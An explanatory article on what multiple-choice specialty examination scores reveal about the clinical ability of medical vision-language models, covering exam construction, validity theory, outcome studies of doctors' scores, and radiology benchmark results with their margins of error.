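# Testing medical vision-language models on specialty examination questions: what the scores show about clinical use

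## Specialty examination questions and how models are tested on them

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers often test medical uses of these models with multiple-choice questions that doctors wrote for training and certifying specialists. A typical question includes a scan, an electrocardiogram or a photograph, a few lines about the patient, and several possible answers, one of which counts as correct. The scores are percentages, which are easy to compare with those of human candidates. It is harder to judge how much the scores show about work with patients, which depends on details of the questions, the examinations they come from and the test itself.

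Most vision-language models join an image encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers. A connecting layer converts these into the same format as the language model's text tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model then processes image and text tokens as one sequence and produces its answer token by token. This design does not ensure that the answer depends on the picture, because a language model can write a fluent and often correct answer from the text alone. Some vision-language models are general-purpose, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and others have had extra medical training. *CNS-Obsidian* (2025) presents one built for a single specialty, neurosurgery.

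### What the examinations decide

Doctors answer multiple-choice questions at several points in their careers, and the stakes differ a lot. The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has three parts, called Steps, and state medical boards use the results when they grant a first licence to practise. It is a general examination, so someone who has passed it may practise medicine but is not yet a radiologist or a neurosurgeon.

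Residents in specialist training sit an in-training examination once a year. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a 130-question examination called the DXIT. Programme directors receive each resident's percentage correct and percentile rank, and residents use the results to find gaps in their knowledge. ACR's *DXIT Program FAQ* warns against using the score as a qualification for promotion or certification.

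Board certification comes at the end of training and attests that a doctor has the knowledge and skill to practise the specialty safely and effectively, according to Canon, Podgorsak and Wagner (2025), writing for the American Board of Radiology (ABR) in *Volunteers Play Crucial Role in Creating Relevant and Appropriate Exams*. In 2012 the ABR replaced its oral examination with two computer-based exams that use many images, a Core exam on diagnostic knowledge and a Certifying exam on clinical judgement, according to RSNA's *A Closer Look at the Present—and Future—of the ABR Exam*. The Certifying exam will return to an oral format in 2028. Simoneaux, Morgan and colleagues (2024) explain in *New DR Oral Exam Builds on Previous Model with Scoring Rubrics* that the board wants to assess higher-order skills of clinical practice, which they contrast with the knowledge that multiple-choice questions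 can test.

Poland's board certification examination, the PES, also has a written and an oral part. The written part typically has 120 questions with five options each, and candidates need 60% to pass. Since 2022, those who score at least 70% have not had to take the oral. All of them have already finished the required specialist training, including clinical practice, courses and procedures, so the written score is a final addition to much other evidence. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) draws its test set for vision-language models from these written examinations.

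Self-assessment examinations have the lowest stakes. The Congress of Neurological Surgeons (CNS) sells SANS, a collection of 100-question modules for practising and trainee neurosurgeons. CNS's *SANS Lifelong Learning* offers up to ten continuing-education credits for a module, but SANS results don't determine who may operate. The tests of *CNS-Obsidian* used SANS as the human-written examination, and a good score on it is not equivalent to passing the neurosurgery boards.

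### How questions and pass marks come about

An ABR examination starts with a blueprint, a plan of what the questions should cover and in what balance. A volunteer from the field then drafts an item, which is one question with everything shown to the candidate. *The Life Cycle of an ABR Exam Question* (Podgorsak, Covey and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts: a stem (the text that poses the question), often a set of images, one correct answer called the key, two to four wrong answers called distractors, and a reference that supports the key. The distractors must be plausible but not defensible as correct answers. Staff check the images for quality and for anything that could identify a patient, and editors review the wording. A subspecialty committee then reviews the item, first online and later by video, to remove ambiguity. The board produces about 5,000 new items a year in this way. It also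 draws on a bank of thousands of old items, which it monitors to check that they still perform well, according to ABR (2017).

The National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-owns the USMLE, also tests new items by placing them unscored on real examination forms. Its statisticians study the responses before an item counts towards anyone's result (NBME, 2026). The two most important figures here are difficulty and discrimination, both defined in the *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021). Difficulty is the share of candidates who get the item right; above 95% or below 30%, the item yields little information about the group. Discrimination is the correlation between success on the item and the score on the whole test. It runs from −1 to +1, and a good item has a clearly positive value, since people who know the subject should get it right more often than people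 who don't. Both figures describe human candidates. An item may separate strong residents from weak ones very well and still be easy for a model for reasons unrelated to medicine, and none of these steps checks for that.

The ABR sets its pass mark with the Angoff method, in which a panel of specialists judges whether a minimally competent radiologist would answer each item correctly. Cooke, who served on such a panel, writes in *Volunteer Gets Hands-On Knowledge of Angoff Process* that the word "would" makes the task hard, because judges must predict what this radiologist would do rather than decide what they ought to know. In the common form of the method, each judge estimates the probability of a correct answer to each item. The judges' estimates are averaged for each item, and the sum of the averages is the pass mark. For five items with averages of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the pass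 mark is 3.4, or 68%.

Harder items get lower ratings, so a harder paper has a lower pass mark. Wagner (2024), in *ABR Methods and Motives Explained in Q&A with Executive Director*, gives this as part of the answer to candidates who complain about difficulty. The Polish pass mark of 60% is not adjusted for difficulty. What it means to say that a model "passed" therefore depends on how the pass mark was set. Pass marks are also set for whole papers, so when researchers use only the questions with images, no panel has set a pass mark for that selection.

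Some items are still faulty after all this. After each examination, the ABR runs a statistical check for problems such as items with two reasonably correct answers, and it can drop faulty items from scoring before candidates see their results. Pokrywka and colleagues likewise left out questions that the Polish examination centre had marked as invalid or out of date.

### One question taken apart

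Pokrywka and colleagues give an English translation of an item from the spring 2023 emergency medicine exam. Its stem consists of a description of the image, a head CT of a patient after trauma, and an instruction to pick the false statement about the condition shown.

The statements concern bleeding inside the skull. In an epidural haematoma, blood collects between the bone and the dura, the tough outer membrane around the brain, while in a subdural haematoma it collects underneath the dura. The table gives shortened versions of the five options and compares them with the textbook description of each condition.

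| Option | Statement, shortened | Epidural haematoma | Subdural haematoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The usual cause is a torn middle meningeal artery | True | False |
| B | The patient classically passes out, recovers for a while (the "lucid interval") and then worsens | True | Not the classic course |
| C | The blood lies between skull and dura | True | False |
| D | The collection is lens-shaped and stops at the skull's sutures | True | False |
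| E (key) | The usual cause is injury to the bridging veins | False | True |

A candidate who solves the item as intended first sees on the scan a lens-shaped collection against the inside of the skull and recognises an epidural haematoma. A crescent along the surface of the brain would have pointed to a subdural haematoma. Only this diagnosis requires the image. The rest requires textbook knowledge of which vessel bleeds, where the blood goes and how the patient behaves, and the candidate must remember to choose the false statement.

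But one can also answer the question without looking at the scan. Options A and E name different usual causes of the same condition, so they cannot both be true. Only one statement in the list is false, so B, C and D must be true. C defines an epidural haematoma, which means the vessel is the artery and the answer is E.

The question can also be answered without the stem. Four of the five options describe an epidural haematoma, and one, E, describes a subdural haematoma. Someone who sees only the options does not know whether to look for a true or a false statement, or which haematoma the image shows. But only one option can be correct, and it must be E, which is the only false statement about an epidural haematoma and the only true statement about a subdural one.

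Pokrywka and colleagues say this item requires the model to combine the scan with medical knowledge. A doctor probably would, but a correct answer of E is no evidence that a model did. The options may give away the answer more than in most items, though in the same 2026 tests GPT-5.6-sol chose the correct answer from the options alone in 42.9% of the text-only questions. The guide by Billings and colleagues advises against "find the false statement" questions and recommends that candidates should usually be able to work out the answer with the options covered, which this stem doesn't allow.

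### How researchers put the questions to a model

Models are usually tested zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contains no worked examples and the testers have not trained the model on the examination. Pokrywka and colleagues used a short Polish prompt that describes the questions as single-choice items from a medical examination for physicians, instructs the model to select exactly one letter from A to E, and forbids explanations or any other text. They attached the image to the prompt. For models that supported it, they also restricted the output to the five letters, so that a model that could not interpret the image still had to answer.

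Other teams let the model write more. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come?*, asked models to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, then scored only the boxed answer against the correct option. Many recent models also reason at length before answering unless someone turns this off, and the setting can matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.4-nano did far better on the Polish questions with reasoning on than with it off. Some testers ask the model each question several times and keep the most frequent answer, which reduces random variation but gives the model more attempts than a candidate has.

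Accuracy is the number of answers that match the key divided by the number of items. The chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 1/*k* for items with *k* options, or 20% with five options and 33% with three. If a candidate knows the answer to a fraction *K* of five-option items and guesses blindly on the rest, the expected score is *K* + (1 − *K*)/5, so the Polish pass mark of 60% corresponds to knowing half of the answers. Real candidates and models do better than blind guessing because they can rule out some distractors, so a score well above 20% can still reflect very little knowledge.

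The number of questions also affects how precise a score is. The Polish set has 286 questions with images, so a score of about 75% has a 95% margin of error of roughly five percentage points either way. A lead of two or three points over another model or over human candidates may therefore be due to chance.

### From VQA-RAD to board questions with images

Pokrywka and colleagues trace medical question answering with images to VQA-RAD, a set of clinically generated questions and answers about radiology images that Lau and colleagues published in 2018. A series of shared tasks called VQA-Med began the same year. PathVQA later covered pathology, and SLAKE added questions in Chinese. Many questions in such collections are direct queries about the picture, such as which part of the body it shows or which imaging technique produced it. Researchers still use these collections. In 2025, Liu and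 colleagues tested ten openly available models on VQA-RAD and six other sets.

Researchers first tested language models on text-only medical licensing questions, leaving out questions with images because the models could not process them. By early 2023, ChatGPT scored around the pass mark on sample questions from the USMLE. In a 2024 test by Pokrywka, Kaczmarek and Gorzelańczyk, GPT-4 passed most of 297 written Polish board examinations, again without the images. The release of a version of GPT-4 that accepted images, in autumn 2023, had already made it possible to test the questions researchers had left out. Multilingual sets of medical examination questions with images, including WorldMedQA-V and MMMED, followed in 2025.

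Unlike in VQA-RAD, the image in these questions is often one part of a case that also includes a history, laboratory values and answer options full of medical detail, and it is not always a scan. Of the 286 Polish image questions, 102 have medical images such as scans, microscopy or clinical photographs, and 95 have traces such as electrocardiograms. Most of the others use diagrams, plots or tables. Pokrywka and colleagues found these questions by going through 363 exam papers from 2023 to 2026. At 120 questions a paper, fewer than one question in a hundred was an image question.

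The choice of examinations for such tests depends a good deal on access. The Polish centre publishes its papers on its website after the examination. The USMLE keeps its material confidential and forbids candidates to reconstruct questions from memory. The ACR writes new in-training examinations each year to stop residents from sharing questions, according to its *In-Training Exams*. Researchers therefore work mostly with released papers, sample questions and study material, much of which model developers could also have collected.

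## The argument from an examination score to clinical ability

A model that picks the right option on 80% of a board's image questions has shown that it can pick options. To conclude that it could help a radiologist read scans, one has to make several further claims, and any of them can be false while the others are true. Specialists in educational testing call such a chain of claims a validity argument. For a vision-language model and a specialty examination, it has five premises:

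1. The testers scored the answers correctly. They recorded the option that the model chose, and the key is medically right.
2. The model would score about as well on other items of the same kind, such as next year's paper.
3. The score reflects the construct, meaning the ability that the testers want to measure, and not shortcuts. The construct here is combining image findings with clinical knowledge to choose an answer. A shortcut is a signal that helps to pick the key without this ability, like the answer options in the Polish question about the head CT.
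4. The construct carries over to diagnostic work, where nobody lists five possible answers.
5. All this is enough to justify a given use, for example letting the model flag urgent scans for a radiologist.

Each premise needs its own evidence. Testing the model on ten more examination papers would support the claim about other items, but it would not rule out that the model works out the correct answers from the options. How much evidence is enough depends on the use, because a hospital deciding whether to install a model risks much more than a team choosing which of two models to develop further.

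### Messick and Kane on validity

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity in 1955, for tests of attributes that nobody can measure directly. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, explain the idea with a questionnaire on depression. Criterion validity is whether its scores agree with psychiatrists' diagnoses, and content validity is whether its questions cover all the symptoms. Construct validity in the original sense requires that people's scores differ because some people are more depressed than others.

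Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that what had been treated as separate kinds of validity are all evidence for or against a single judgement about what a score means and what one may do with it. On this view, a test is never valid in itself. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, draw a comparison with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. The test is useful for following the disease after treatment, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because PSA is often high in men without cancer and the result leads to needless biopsies.

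Messick listed five sources of evidence: the content of the test, the way people arrive at their answers, the internal structure of the scores, their relationships with other measures, and the consequences of using them. He also described two problems. The test may leave out important parts of the construct, as a written paper does by not having candidates examine patients. The scores may also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when some candidates are better at exploiting badly written options.

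Michael Kane's method is more useful than a list of sources for deciding where to start. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* describes two steps: stating the intended use and every inference that leads to it, then weighing the evidence for each. Cook and Hatala advise testing the most doubtful assumptions first. They list four inferences: from performance to score (scoring), from score to the whole range of possible test tasks (generalisation), from test to real life (extrapolation), and from there to a decision (implications). The five premises follow this chain but make the claim about the construct a separate link, because it causes so much trouble for models. The table shows roughly how the premises and inferences correspond.

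| Premise | Kane's inference | Messick's main evidence | What one could check for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scoring | Scoring | Response process | Whether the program reads the chosen letter properly and the keys are up to date |
| Similar score on similar items | Generalisation | Internal structure, content | Scores on several papers, with margins of error |
| Construct, not shortcuts | Not separate in the list of four | Content, response process | Scores without the image or without the stem |
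| Carries over to diagnostic work | Extrapolation | Relationships with other measures | Accuracy of the same model on real cases |
| Enough for a given use | Implications | Consequences | Errors and patient outcomes with and without the model |

Evidence can support using a score for one purpose but not another. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* examines a checklist for people who prepare a surgical robot. Independent raters agreed on the scores, and the assessment took place on a working robot. This evidence supports using the checklist in training but doesn't yet justify using it for accreditation.

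### Doctors' scores and their patients

If the argument works for anyone, it should work for doctors. Researchers have tested this by linking doctors' scores to records of their patients' outcomes. Most of the recent evidence concerns the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies specialists in internal medicine in the United States.

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who care for patients on hospital wards. The study covered 455,120 hospital stays between 2017 and 2019 by patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. They compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for the patients' characteristics and the doctors' experience. Patients whose doctor was in the top quarter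 of certification scores were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctor was in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). Since 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, that is roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. Readmissions within seven days were 9.3% lower. Within 30 days, deaths were only 3.5% lower and readmissions did not differ.

The same study also looked at milestone ratings, the training programme's assessment of a resident's competence at the end of residency. Patients of highly rated doctors did no better than patients of doctors with low ratings, even when the rating was for medical knowledge. The confidence interval for seven-day deaths ranged from 5.2% fewer to 10.6% more for highly rated doctors, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the multiple-choice examination provided information about patient care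 that ratings from people who had worked with these doctors apparently did not.

A later study, described in ABIM (2025), supports the same conclusion. It covered more than 4,000 hospitalists who took ABIM's newer assessment, which is open-book and has up to 30 questions every three months. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter had 8% lower seven-day mortality than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 hospital stays. The researchers used stays from the two years before the doctors joined the assessment, so feedback from the questions cannot explain the difference.

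Licensing scores show a similar pattern. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, analysed 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania with one of five conditions, such as heart failure or stroke, treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 hospitals. Each standard-deviation increase in a doctor's average USMLE score was associated with 6% lower odds that a patient died in hospital (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). At the average death rate of 2.7%, this amounts to one to two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

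Outpatient results show a larger difference. In *Association between primary care physician diagnostic knowledge and death*, Gray, Vandergrift and McCoy (2021) studied primary care visits with a particular risk of diagnostic error. ABIM reports that patients whose doctors did well on the diagnostic questions of its recertification examination had a 35% lower risk of death.

Older research is less consistent, although much of it measures whether doctors were certified rather than how well they scored. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* reviews a study of 101,251 Medicare patients with heart attacks. Certified doctors gave the recommended drugs more often, but their patients were no more likely to survive. Another study of heart attacks found lower mortality among certified doctors' patients.

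The closest human parallel to a test with images comes from breast screening. *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) describes PERFORMS, a scheme that is compulsory for everyone who reads screening mammograms in the UK. Each year readers assess two sets of sixty cases, which include a high share of difficult cancers. *Relationship Between Mammography Readers Real-life Performance and Performance in a Test set* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2020) compared the test results of 452 readers in England with their screening records and found that the two correlated. Readers whose test results were outliers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, against 7.9 for the rest. This test closely resembles the job, since in both the reader looks at mammograms and decides whether to call the woman back.

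These studies give real support for inferring a doctor's clinical ability from an examination score, but they are all observational, and people with a stake in the examinations wrote several of them. The lead author of the 2024 study works for ABIM, and the team behind the USMLE study includes staff of the board that co-owns the examination. Bruce Landon, a co-author of the 2024 study, says in ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) that the examinations measure knowledge that "directly translates into improved outcomes for patients". That claim goes beyond the data, since high scorers may also be more careful or work harder.

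The differences are also small for judging individual doctors. Abulela and colleagues attribute only about 5% of the variation in the likelihood of death to differences between doctors, and 12% to differences between hospitals. Patients of doctors who had gone to medical school abroad had 17% lower odds of dying, a larger gap than the one associated with a difference of one standard deviation in the score.

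### What stands behind a doctor's score

These studies compare practising doctors who scored high with those who scored lower. They include nobody who scored high without medical training, so they cannot show how well the score alone indicates clinical ability.

Certification bodies don't rely on an examination score alone. For ABIM certification, a doctor must also complete medical school and residency, hold a licence and meet requirements for procedures, according to *Relationship between internal medicine program board examination pass rates, accreditation standards*. Senior doctors watch residents work with patients for years and can stop one who is unsafe. Some boards add an oral examination, which American radiology is about to bring back. Checks may continue after certification. *Redeveloping a workplace-based assessment program for physicians using Kane's validity framework* describes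 how Ontario's medical regulator has peers assess doctors in their own practice, to give them feedback and find those who need follow-up.

These checks also cover things that the written examinations miss. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* reports that licensing scores predicted family medicine residents' later examination scores but did not correlate with their milestone ratings. The ratings may be the reason, since the hospitalist study found that they were the measure unrelated to patients' survival. The missing correlation therefore may not show that examinations mostly predict other examinations.

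The argument is also supported by a fact so familiar that people rarely mention it, which is that abilities tend to occur together in people. A resident who knows that an epidural haematoma usually comes from a torn artery learned this while also looking at head CTs, talking to patients with head injuries and noticing when somebody is getting worse. The examination tests a sample of the knowledge, and people who have the knowledge usually have the other skills too. This probably explains much of why a written test can predict deaths on a ward, though none of the outcome studies separates the effect of these other skills from the effect of knowledge itself.

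Little of this is available for a vision-language model, which has not completed a residency or worked with patients under a supervisor for several years. Its abilities come from training on text and images, and nobody can assume that they occur together as they do in people. A model may correctly list every cause of intracranial bleeding but be poor at finding the blood on a scan, and models do answer many image questions correctly when testers remove the image. A developer can also replace a model overnight with a new version under the same product name, whereas a doctor does not change so suddenly. Cook and Hatala write that validity evidence strictly applies only to the purpose, context and group of learners in which researchers collected it, and the evidence in the outcome studies came from doctors.

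This holds even for a test as close to the job as PERFORMS. In 2023 researchers gave an AI system 120 PERFORMS examinations and set its threshold to match the average human reader. The system detected 91% of the cancers and correctly cleared 77% of the other cases, against 90% and 76% for 552 human readers, Radiology Business reported. This is good evidence of how well the system reads mammograms, since it had no answer options to exploit. But the link between PERFORMS and real screening results was established with human readers. Researchers still have to establish it for software, which may fail on different women or different machines than human readers do.

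Boards examine doctors on paper partly because they can't observe each candidate with a thousand comparable patients. But a hospital can run a model on a thousand archived cases in an afternoon without affecting any patient's care. Direct evidence of clinical ability is therefore much easier to get for models than for doctors, so there is less excuse for not collecting it.

### The dispute over medical benchmarks

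In February 2025 the computer scientist Deborah Raji and her co-authors, Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer, argued in *NEJM AI* that examination-style benchmarks distract the field. According to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, they argue that the tests leave out the complexity of real cases, can't assess tasks such as summarising a conversation, and poorly represent what nurses and other staff know because they are based on doctors' knowledge. The article also cites a review in which only 5% of studies evaluating language models in health care used real patient data. Raji's main worry is that hospitals are now acting on expectations that came largely from examination scores.

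Raji also told Science News that such questions are "not indicative" of how even real doctors perform. The outcome studies contradict this, at least as a general statement. The criticism is stronger without this claim, because it requires only that scores mean less for models than for people.

Wider reviews raise the same concern. *Beyond the Leaderboard* checks 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria and finds a profound disconnect between the benchmarks and clinical practice. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which covers 445 articles on language-model benchmarks in general, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading if the benchmark has low construct validity.

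Alaa and colleagues went further and tried to measure validity. They used MedQA, a set of text-only, USMLE-style questions, and records from a large academic hospital. For each question, they found ten doctors' notes whose assessment and plan contained the correct drug or diagnosis. They then compared each model's accuracy on the questions with its accuracy on the matching patients. In the table, the first three columns of figures come from their paper. The last is calculated from the other three, assuming that all matched notes count equally.

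| Model | MedQA | All patient notes | Notes where the model got the question right | Notes where it got the question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | about 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | about 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | about 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
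| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |

Every model did worse on patient notes than on exam questions, probably partly because the notes came without answer options. The notes also contain far more medical concepts than the questions, many of them irrelevant to the decision. The ranking of the models also changed. Llama 3 was second to last on MedQA and first on the notes, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is close to zero. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the notes, which lowers its score, but excluding GPT-4 barely changes the correlation.

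Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct answer on MedQA doesn't strongly predict success with similar patients, since the figures in the third column are only a little higher than those in the second. That comparison understates the benchmark's predictive value, because the second column already includes the cases in the third. The last two columns make a fairer comparison, and they differ by at least 17 points for five of the seven models. Some of that gap may arise because common diseases are easier in both settings. Still, a model's answers to the questions do seem to help predict which cases it can handle. The questions don't rank the seven models correctly, though seven is a small sample.

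Defenders of examination scores concede that a score is an imperfect proxy for clinical ability, but argue that it can still rank models and rule out weak ones. Ranking is the main test of this defence. The defence has practical weight because researchers can run a question set in an afternoon, while few can deploy a model in a hospital. Alaa and colleagues themselves expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to evaluate new models.

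How reliably examination scores rank models by clinical performance depends on the correlation between the two. Suppose they are jointly normally distributed across models, with correlation *r*. Then the chance that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen models also performs better clinically is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. A correlation of 0.8 gives 80%, 0.5 gives 67%, and 0.3 gives 60%. For two models with nearly equal scores, the chance is close to 50% unless the correlation is very high.

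The evidence on how well examination scores correlate with clinical ability is mixed. A 2026 comparison in *Nature Medicine* tested general models against two tools made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini led on USMLE questions with 97.4%, while the tools scored 89.6% and 88.4%. The general models also beat the tools in realistic health conversations and on real queries from doctors. In the conversations, however, GPT came first with 88.0%, while Gemini scored 79.3%.

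Systems ranked differently on NOHARM, which tests whether their recommendations could harm patients. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built it from 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. In the version with tests from spring 2026, following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Clinical tools that search medical literature did better in that version than general models. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) reports that, in an earlier round of 31 models, safety was only moderately correlated with results on knowledge benchmarks. If "moderately" means a correlation of about 0.5, the model with the higher benchmark score would be the safer of two about two times in three.

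Examination scores are more useful for ruling out weak models than for identifying clinically able ones. A system that can't answer questions about epidural haematomas is unlikely to be able to manage patients who have one. Wu and colleagues make the same point about accuracy in general, which they call "necessary but insufficient". Orpomed came last on MedQA and also came last with patients. However, scores rule out few models once they all do well, and the weakest of the tools above already got 88% on USMLE questions.

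The test format can also cause a low score. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski describes a 2026 study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the severity of 52% of emergencies. The researchers had made it choose one option after a single message. OpenAI reran the test and let the model ask questions, and in over 80% of the apparently worrying cases it asked for more information first. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that result, but a separate group at Macquarie University also found that the rate of underestimation depended heavily on the format. Kucharski also asks what would have happened if OpenEvidence, which announced a perfect USMLE score in 2025, had done badly. People might have dismissed the examination as unrealistic or seen a weakness to fix. Developers should not advertise a good score on an examination they would have dismissed if the score had been bad.

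### Evidence that would decide between them

Both sides predict how closely examination scores correlate with performance on real cases, so one study could largely settle the disagreement. Researchers would give a few dozen models, from weak to leading, the same board questions with images. They would then give the models consecutive cases from several hospitals, with the scans and records that doctors had at the time, and check the answers against diagnoses confirmed later. The cases should be consecutive because hand-picked ones tend to be tidier and more interesting than usual. MedQA and NOHARM cannot replace such a study because both are text-only.

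If the two rankings agreed closely, including among the leading models, the defenders would be right that the score can guide a choice between those models. If the rankings agreed only across the whole range, the score could only screen out weaker models. If models above a given score were still unsafe about as often as those below it, the score would not work for screening either. The study should also test a simpler predictor, such as the score on the same questions without images. If that predicted performance on real cases equally well, the image questions would add nothing to the prediction.

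Hospitals need not share patient data for this. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run the public benchmarks and the comparison with their own records locally, then publish only the results, which could be used to rank benchmarks as well as models. Even a very high correlation would not establish the last premise, because it would show which model is better on hospital cases but not whether any model is good enough to use. Showing that a model is good enough requires a stated use, a limit on acceptable errors and trials with the doctors who would work with it.

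## What models score and how that compares with doctors

Most published scores on specialty questions with images come from radiology. One of the field's best-studied tests is the Japan Diagnostic Radiology Board Examination, which requires at least five years of radiology training. Nearly every question has images. Only members of the Japan Radiological Society can download the exam papers, so models are less likely to have been trained on these questions than on those from an openly published exam.

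*Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (Hirano, Miki and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models between 18 April and 1 May 2025 on 233 items from the 2021, 2023 and 2024 exams. The society does not release the correct answers, so at least three board-certified radiologists worked them out, and the team dropped items on which the radiologists disagreed. Each model answered every item once with the images and once with the text alone.

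| Model | With images | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72% | 67% |
| o4-mini | 70% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 59% |
| GPT-4.5 | 67% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 42% | 44% |

The images made a statistically significant difference only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. The top model, o3, got 12 more items right with images than without, a difference that could be due to chance. It scored higher without images than GPT-4.1 did with them, so the ranking partly reflects how well the models handle text.

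Two radiologists, with 2 and 18 years of experience, then rated the explanations that four of the models gave for the 92 items from 2024. They used a scale from 1 to 5 and did not know which model had written each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro received median ratings of 4 and 5, and o3 received 4 and 4.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received 3 from both raters, and GPT-4 Turbo received 2 from both. In one item, a man in his thirties had briefly been unable to speak properly. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro described small calcifications and very little contrast agent uptake, and correctly chose oligodendroglioma, a kind of brain tumour. GPT-4 Turbo put the tumour on the wrong side of the brain and chose lymphoma.

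The same team repeated the test in November 2025 with newer models and added the 2025 exam, which brought the total to 327 questions. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 76.8% and GPT-5.1 74.6%. Without images, they scored 74.3%, 70.3% and 71.6%. The improvement with images was significant for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 but not for GPT-5.1.

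A model can answer correctly but read the image poorly. One item showed an ovarian mass in a pregnant woman, with a nodule on its wall that looked like cancer but was benign. All the models chose the right diagnosis, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule, and GPT-5.1 placed the mass on the wrong side. The totals suggest that this was not rare. GPT-5.1 answered 75 of the 94 items from 2025 correctly, but the raters gave its description of the findings a low mark on 34. Since it missed only 19 items, at least 15 of its correct answers, or a fifth, came with a poor description. Sometimes GPT-5.1 had not described the image, which a different prompt might have fixed. Gemini 3 Pro gave at least two correct answers with poorly rated descriptions.

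Text reasoning has the same problem. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, asked four open models to explain why they accepted or rejected each option in questions from the MIR, Spain's entrance exam for specialist training. In 13% to 38% of correct answers, depending on the model, the model rejected at least one wrong option for a clinically unsound reason. Another language model graded the explanations using physicians' written commentaries, so these percentages are rougher than the radiologists' ratings.

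### What 106 questions can show

In *Comparative Performance of Seven Mainstream Large Language Models* (April 2026), Huang, Samvelian and colleagues tested five models that accept images on 106 items from the American College of Radiology's 2022 in-training examination, using the official answer key. They accessed the models through the companies' ordinary consumer products.

| Model | All 106 items | 42 text-only items | 64 items with images |
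|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 95.2% | 64.1% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 72.6% | 90.5% | 60.9% |
| Bing Copilot (GPT-5) | 66.0% | 88.1% | 51.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 66.0% | 90.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 92.9% | 46.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered 81 of the 106 items correctly (76.4%). It would have scored a little higher or lower if the board had asked other questions on the same subjects. The standard error estimates the size of this variation. For accuracy *p* on *n* items, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.764 × 0.236/106), or about 4.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way.

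Huang and colleagues used the Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. With *z* = 1.96, the limits of the interval are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

This moves the centre slightly towards 50%, to 75.5%, and gives an interval of 67.5% to 83.5%. A model that would get 70% of all such questions right could therefore easily have scored 76.4% on these. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions came up, not for errors in the answer key, a badly worded prompt or changes in the model's answers between runs.

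Claude Sonnet 4.5 came last, with an interval of 55.6% to 73.5% that overlaps with Gemini 3 Pro's. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a significant difference, because all the models answered the same questions and hard questions lowered all their scores together. Cochran's Q test accounts for this by using only the questions that some models got right and others got wrong. It gave a *p*-value of 0.281, which means that five equally good models would show a spread at least this large in about 28 of 100 such tests. The 12-question difference between first and last place is therefore not statistically significant. The models may still differ in ability, but the test is too small to tell. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many questions.

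Results by subject are even less reliable because they rest on fewer questions. Huang and colleagues describe a persistent weakness in musculoskeletal imaging, where the models scored 40% to 60%, but those scores come from only ten questions. The confidence interval for four correct answers out of ten runs from 17% to 69%.

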